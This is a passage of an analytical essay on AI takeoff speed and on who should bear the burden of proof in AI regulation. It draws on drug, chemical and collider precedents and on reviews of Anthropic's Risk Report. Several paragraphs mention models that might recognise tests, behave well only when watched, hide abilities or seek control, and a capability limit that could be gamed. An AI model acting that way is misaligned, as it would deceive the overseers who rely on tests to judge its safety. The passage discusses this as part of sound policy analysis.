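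A forecast about acceleration itself is more relevant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt underestimated the strength of the feedback, and gradualists who relied on similar figures have to explain the error. But this is one forecast, and if Tadepalli is right about computing power, AI's contribution may have been near the top of Greenblatt's range.

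*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares testable predictions from the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson with later events, and concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better". Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought promising, would not lead to general AI. He was also right that AI would probably come before computer emulations of human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike, so that one project's improvements would easily help another. He also put more weight on computing power, whereas Yudkowsky thought a 1996 desktop computer might be enough for a human-level mind.

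This record supports Hanson's view that one small project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI as a whole will improve, because many companies can share ideas and still go through a fast takeoff together.

### What each side now has to explain

Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Gradualists therefore need a more specific reply than they needed when Hanson asked for Yudkowsky's core argument. They should say which constraint will slow the feedback loop, and at roughly what speed of research it will take effect.

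People who treat runaway feedback as the default also bear a burden of proof. According to METR, AI cannot yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. A loop that still depends on people for those contributions may behave quite differently from a fully automated one. Supporters of this view also need to show that the recent acceleration was more than a delayed benefit from better training methods and extra chips.

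Some observations over the next year or two would go a long way towards meeting one burden or the other:

| What researchers might observe | Whose case it would support |
|---|---|
| Progress goes from 2 to 4 times the old pace while research compute grows no faster than before | Runaway feedback |
| Several developers speed up again, long after adopting the same training methods | Runaway feedback |
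| AI comes to lead nearly all research at a company, but progress stays at about twice the old pace | Gradual change |
| A company doubles its AI labour with its chips held fixed, and research hardly speeds up | Gradual change |
| World output grows by close to 19% a year for several years before AI far surpasses people | Gradual change, by Christiano's test |

None of these would be conclusive alone. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance. They think progress has a 60% chance of reaching four times the old pace by the end of 2027 if a fast takeoff is coming, and a 15% chance if it isn't. Reaching that pace would raise their estimate to 31% (a likelihood ratio of 4), and not reaching it would lower the estimate to about 5%. Outsiders can make either update only if companies publish both their pace of progress and the computing power behind it, because a faster pace that came from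 more chips would be much weaker evidence of runaway feedback.

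## Who must show safety in other risk disputes and in AI rules

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how much AI is speeding up its own development, so outsiders would find it hard to prove that a fast takeoff is coming. Governments have faced the same difficulty with drugs and chemicals, whose makers know far more about them than anyone else. According to a handbook on precaution in the documents of California's environmental agency (CalEPA, 2016), the public has usually had to prove that an activity is dangerous, while those carrying it out have been presumed innocent. Some laws keep that arrangement and others reverse it, and their results suggest the drawbacks of each choice.

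### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protection against a grave harm before anyone has proved it. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Canada's main environmental law contains the same definition, according to a witness at a parliamentary committee hearing recorded by openparliament.ca.

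Principle 15 does little more than rule out one excuse for delay. It doesn't require polluters to prove anything, and because the measures have to be cost-effective, somebody still has to estimate how likely the damage is. In his conversation with Mara, Tom argued that companies need not prepare for a fast takeoff because she hadn't proved that one was coming. Principle 15 rules out that argument, but Tom could still reply that the preparations aren't worth the money.

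The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Under SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, people should take precautions when an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever wants to carry out the activity bears the burden of proof. The statement does not set a standard of proof, so a company might have to show only that its product is more likely than not to be harmless, or that harm is almost impossible. Hayes (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle*, found lawyers still divided about what the principle means and where it applies, despite a growing body of case law.

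The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions it calls for. Strict rules on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal, and slow approval of medicines may leave sick people untreated. A regulator required to prove its own rules harmless could not do so. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

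The objection applies to AI. A company can't prove that training a more powerful system won't set off a disastrous takeoff, and a government can't prove that halting training won't cause deaths by delaying medicines or give the lead to a less careful country. A rule that puts the burden of proof on both forbids both the training and the halt, although one of them has to happen.

Some philosophers have answered Sunstein by narrowing the precautionary principle. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply the worst-case rule only when decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the safest option's guaranteed minimum, and the other options have unacceptable worst cases. The threats must also be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger.

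Preparing for a fast takeoff fits these conditions fairly well, but a long halt fits them less well. Someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the gains advanced AI could bring over the status quo, and the worst cases of a halt may also be terrible. Disputants would also have to agree that a fast takeoff is realistic, so applying Gardiner's rule still leaves a smaller version of the original dispute over the burden of proof.

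Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers Sunstein more directly. In Steel's account, each version of the principle specifies how much evidence of a threat is enough, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also pass a consistency test: the same version of the principle must not count against it. If several precautions pass, people should prefer the less costly ones.

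Suppose the rule is to avoid anything with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. An intelligence explosion is such a route, so the rule counts against unrestricted development. If a twenty-year halt would leave the world exposed to engineered pandemics that AI could have prevented, the rule counts against the halt too, so the halt fails Steel's test. Requiring companies to report how fast their research is going has no obvious route to catastrophe, so it passes. The test therefore avoids paralysis, but its results depend on how much evidence makes a route "plausible". If the standard is low enough, someone could find a route from almost any policy to catastrophe.

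### Five ways of assigning the burden

Past disputes over risk differ in who had to show what, and in how much evidence was enough:

| Case | Who had to show what | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs after 1962 | The maker, that a drug is safe and works | Well-controlled trials | Fewer new drugs, and fewer useless ones |
| US chemicals under the 1976 law | The regulator, that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk | Substantial evidence, plus the least burdensome remedy | Restrictions on five existing chemicals or groups in about 30 years |
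| EU chemicals under REACH | The maker, what the hazards are and how to control them | More test data for larger quantities | Over 20,000 registered chemicals, many with gaps in the data |
| Recombinant DNA after 1975 | The researcher, that containment matches the estimated risk | Expert judgement | Research continued and the rules loosened |
| Large Hadron Collider | The laboratory, that collisions would not cause a disaster | Published arguments from physics | The collider has run since 2008 without harm |

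Starting in 1938, American drug makers had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market under this law by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies elsewhere. In 1962 Congress reversed the default by keeping each new drug off the market until the FDA approved it, and it also required makers to show that their drugs worked.

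Both the old default and the new one had drawbacks. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of them, about 31%, ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the change to 16 a year afterwards, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Even if the law caused only part of the decline, some patients probably went without drugs that would have helped them.

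For chemicals, the burden of proof also affected how much anyone knew about the risks. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Before requiring a company to test a chemical, the agency generally had to find that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which is difficult without tests. In the first three decades, it required tests on about 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. Congress strengthened the law in 2016.

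The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, took the opposite approach, often summarised as "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year has to register it with safety data. For the most worrying substances, a company needs permission and has to show that it can control the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. But authorities who want a general restriction still have to show an unacceptable risk. Putting the burden on companies hasn't guaranteed good evidence. In 2018 German government scientists found that about a third of the files they checked on high-volume chemicals lacked required information.

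The American law discouraged companies from testing their products, because the results might give the EPA the evidence it needed to act. If governments could restrict an AI company only after proving that its research was accelerating dangerously, the company would have a similar incentive not to measure the acceleration, or to keep the measurements private.

Molecular biologists applied a burden of proof that grew with the risk. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under containment. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Riskier ones needed sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside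 the laboratory. Scientists put off the most dangerous experiments.

The US National Institutes of Health turned this into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence arrived. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less dangerous than the virus itself. Nobody knew this in 1974, and a pause of less than a year did relatively little harm, though critics could say the precautions had been unnecessary.

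No such small-scale test was possible for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where some people feared that collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. CERN's safety group answered in 2008 that cosmic rays had already caused the equivalent of about 100,000 complete collider programmes on Earth. But cosmic rays produce fast-moving particles, which might fly straight through the planet, whereas the collider might produce slow ones that stayed. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this objection by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such particles and have survived for billions of years.

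In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned that an expert's safety argument may itself be wrong, and used the Large Hadron Collider as an example. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Ord and colleagues concluded that CERN's report should not be the last word on the collider's safety.

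A second argument helps most if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Suppose that each of two safety arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

But if both rely on an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 0.5%, which is fifty times higher. Safety arguments about AI often share assumptions.

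### How often the alarm was false

Opponents of precaution often cite past scares as false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 claimed false alarms for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a risk that later evidence showed to be absent or very small. Four of the 88 qualified: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a disease of maize. In many of the other cases, the risk was real, the evidence remained unsettled, or regulators had never acted.

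The review is a good answer to people who cite the whole list as proof that precaution usually fails. It doesn't show that only 4.5% of precautions are unnecessary, because the 88 cases came from critics' writings rather than a random sample of regulations. Critics can also object to leaving unsettled cases out of the count, since some may turn out to be false alarms. A larger omission is the harm a slow approval system can do without any alarm. A list of false alarms would not include a useful drug that a company abandoned because the trials would be too expensive.

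Even a perfect count would not settle who should bear the burden of proof for AI, because a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been worth taking. The count would be more useful if it included the losses from each unnecessary precaution and from each failure to take a needed one.

### What carries over to AI

The best reason for giving AI developers a burden of production is that they have the information. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* a "massive information asymmetry" that makes it hard for outside scientists to take part in discussions of safety standards. Cotra wants companies and investigators to publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views. Even METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, could not publish most of the evidence behind its assessment of research speed.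 Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is very unlikely can still accept that a developer should produce the figures, just as a judge may ask for records from the only party who has them.

Irreversibility matters for AI as it did in the earlier cases. Regulators can withdraw a drug, though too late for the patients it has already harmed, whereas nobody could have reversed a collider disaster. A fast takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes, so there is reason to ask for evidence beforehand. In a gradual takeoff, regulators could learn from early accidents, so people who expect one can reasonably rely more on incident reports and lawsuits.

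AI developers can't use repeated trials the way drug companies do. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing each by luck, its chance of passing both is 1 in 1,600. This makes the standard of proof fairly exact, because trial patients resemble the patients who will later take the drug.

Trials can also put an upper limit on the risk of a rare failure, but only if there are many of them. If each trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. NASA would have needed about 300,000 launches without a failure to support a space shuttle risk of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone. An AI company might well run a system millions of times, but its next system will be more capable, and the old system's safety record may not apply to it. AI also has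 no equivalent of cosmic rays, which had exposed the Earth to similar collisions before the collider was built.

AI safety has no agreed test of harm either. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to seize control, and that a company's training may only have taught its models to do well on the tests. Ability has also become hard to measure. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic.

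Without an agreed test, a regulator could interpret a rule that developers must "prove safety" strictly enough to reject every argument or loosely enough to accept a confident promise. This is a reason to start with the burden of production. Cotra likewise thinks producing much more evidence is more urgent than verifying the claims companies make now.

### What AI laws make developers show

The main AI laws mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. As with a presumption in court, the developer can try to rebut this with well-supported arguments that the model is an exception. Unless the rebuttal succeeds, the developer has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft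 and report serious incidents.

A developer does not need a licence to release such a model, though the European Commission can later demand changes or restrict it. Developers carry the burden of proof but largely choose the standard. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and those who sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and to go ahead only if they judge a model to be within that limit. The risks they must consider include loss of control.

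California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from models they use internally, which matters because a fast takeoff might happen inside a company before it released anything. But a developer doesn't have to persuade the state that a model is safe. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published plans and incident reports.

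The laws use a training compute threshold to decide which models to cover, and this may work badly in a takeoff driven by software. If AI researchers found ways to get the same ability from a tenth of the compute, a model could stay below the threshold while matching earlier models that were well above it.

### Safety cases that companies write for themselves

Anthropic has taken on a greater burden than these laws require by publishing arguments that its models pose little risk. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, into eight claims. For example, the company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if some models were misaligned. Critics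 can attack each claim separately, as Chalmers wanted critics to do with his premises.

However, some of the claims could fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could hide its abilities and appear to have good intentions, so one false assumption would weaken several claims. Anthropic also acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, a case based on experience with earlier models would give little protection.

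METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

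Anthropic therefore met its burden if its conclusion only has to be more likely than not, but not if the company has to rule out misalignment with confidence. An argument based on reliable safeguards could also last longer than an argument that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which stops working once a stronger model exists. In a fast takeoff, that might be within weeks.

In May, METR (2026) similarly judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that sets such a threshold takes on the burden of showing that it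 has not been crossed, and Anthropic had not convinced METR of this.

The reviewers also depended on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. By contrast, an FDA reviewer can reject a drug company's application without its permission. Still, METR published criticism that Anthropic could have blocked, so the arrangement produced useful evidence without any power of enforcement.

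### Limits that move when safety improves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed assigning the burden more strongly to developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

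Under this proposal, a developer would have to stop at each limit unless it could justify going further. This resembles the Asilomar approach, which placed few requirements on ordinary experiments and more on dangerous ones. People with different views about takeoff speed could accept the proposal, because a gradual takeoff would leave time to meet each requirement and a fast one would reach the limits quickly. But according to Constantin, OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, developers have no definite standard of proof to meet, and no one is assigned to judge whether they have met it.

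OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it had two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Setting the limit slightly lower could therefore allow much more capable models.

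One advantage of perplexity over the computing thresholds in current laws is that it improves when a company finds a more efficient way to train. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it much better than computing power alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure for pacing development.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but objected to basing a limit on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. A limit on loss would have treated them as equally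 capable because both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

This is a serious problem for anyone worried about a fast takeoff, because an AI that improved itself mainly through reinforcement learning could keep its loss within the limit while its abilities rose far beyond what the limit was meant to allow. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't compare the results. Kaplan's objections apply to a limit based on loss alone, not to the idea that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before going further. Kaplan also offered to work on shared measures.

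### The case against strong regulation

Opponents of strong regulation would keep the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that those technologies will do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly demand that governments justify restrictions to the people who bear them. Experience with drug regulation gives this view some support, since nobody can identify most of the patients who would have benefited from a medicine that was never developed.

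Strict approval rules might also concentrate power. If only two or three companies could afford to prepare a safety case, the rules would protect them from competitors. A regulator without an agreed test might block useful systems on officials' hunches, or approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence. Newsom raised a similar worry about false confidence when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could make people feel safer than they were. One country's rules might also slow its own companies while others caught up. This concern can support either fewer rules or wider ones. OpenAI, for example, argues for shared limits partly because cautious companies could otherwise fall behind.

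These are good reasons not to demand proof of safety for every model, but weaker reasons to oppose reporting requirements, which cost much less and help both sides find out who is right. Thierer's default works best when early harms are small and visible, because people then have time to make the compelling case it requires. If a takeoff happened inside a company over a few months, the evidence might come too late or never reach anyone outside the company.

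Companies have also resisted binding limits because they want to be able to change their plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic had dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53. Flexibility is valuable when nobody knows which tests will work, but a company has a very light burden of proof if it can revise the standard whenever it falls short.

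Calvin also criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In Calvin's reading, it would override parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company from developing or releasing a system. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. If that reading is right, officials who feared a fast takeoff would have to prove the danger to a high standard, much as the EPA did with asbestos, using evidence held mostly by the company they wanted to stop. They might have months to do it instead of the EPA's ten years.
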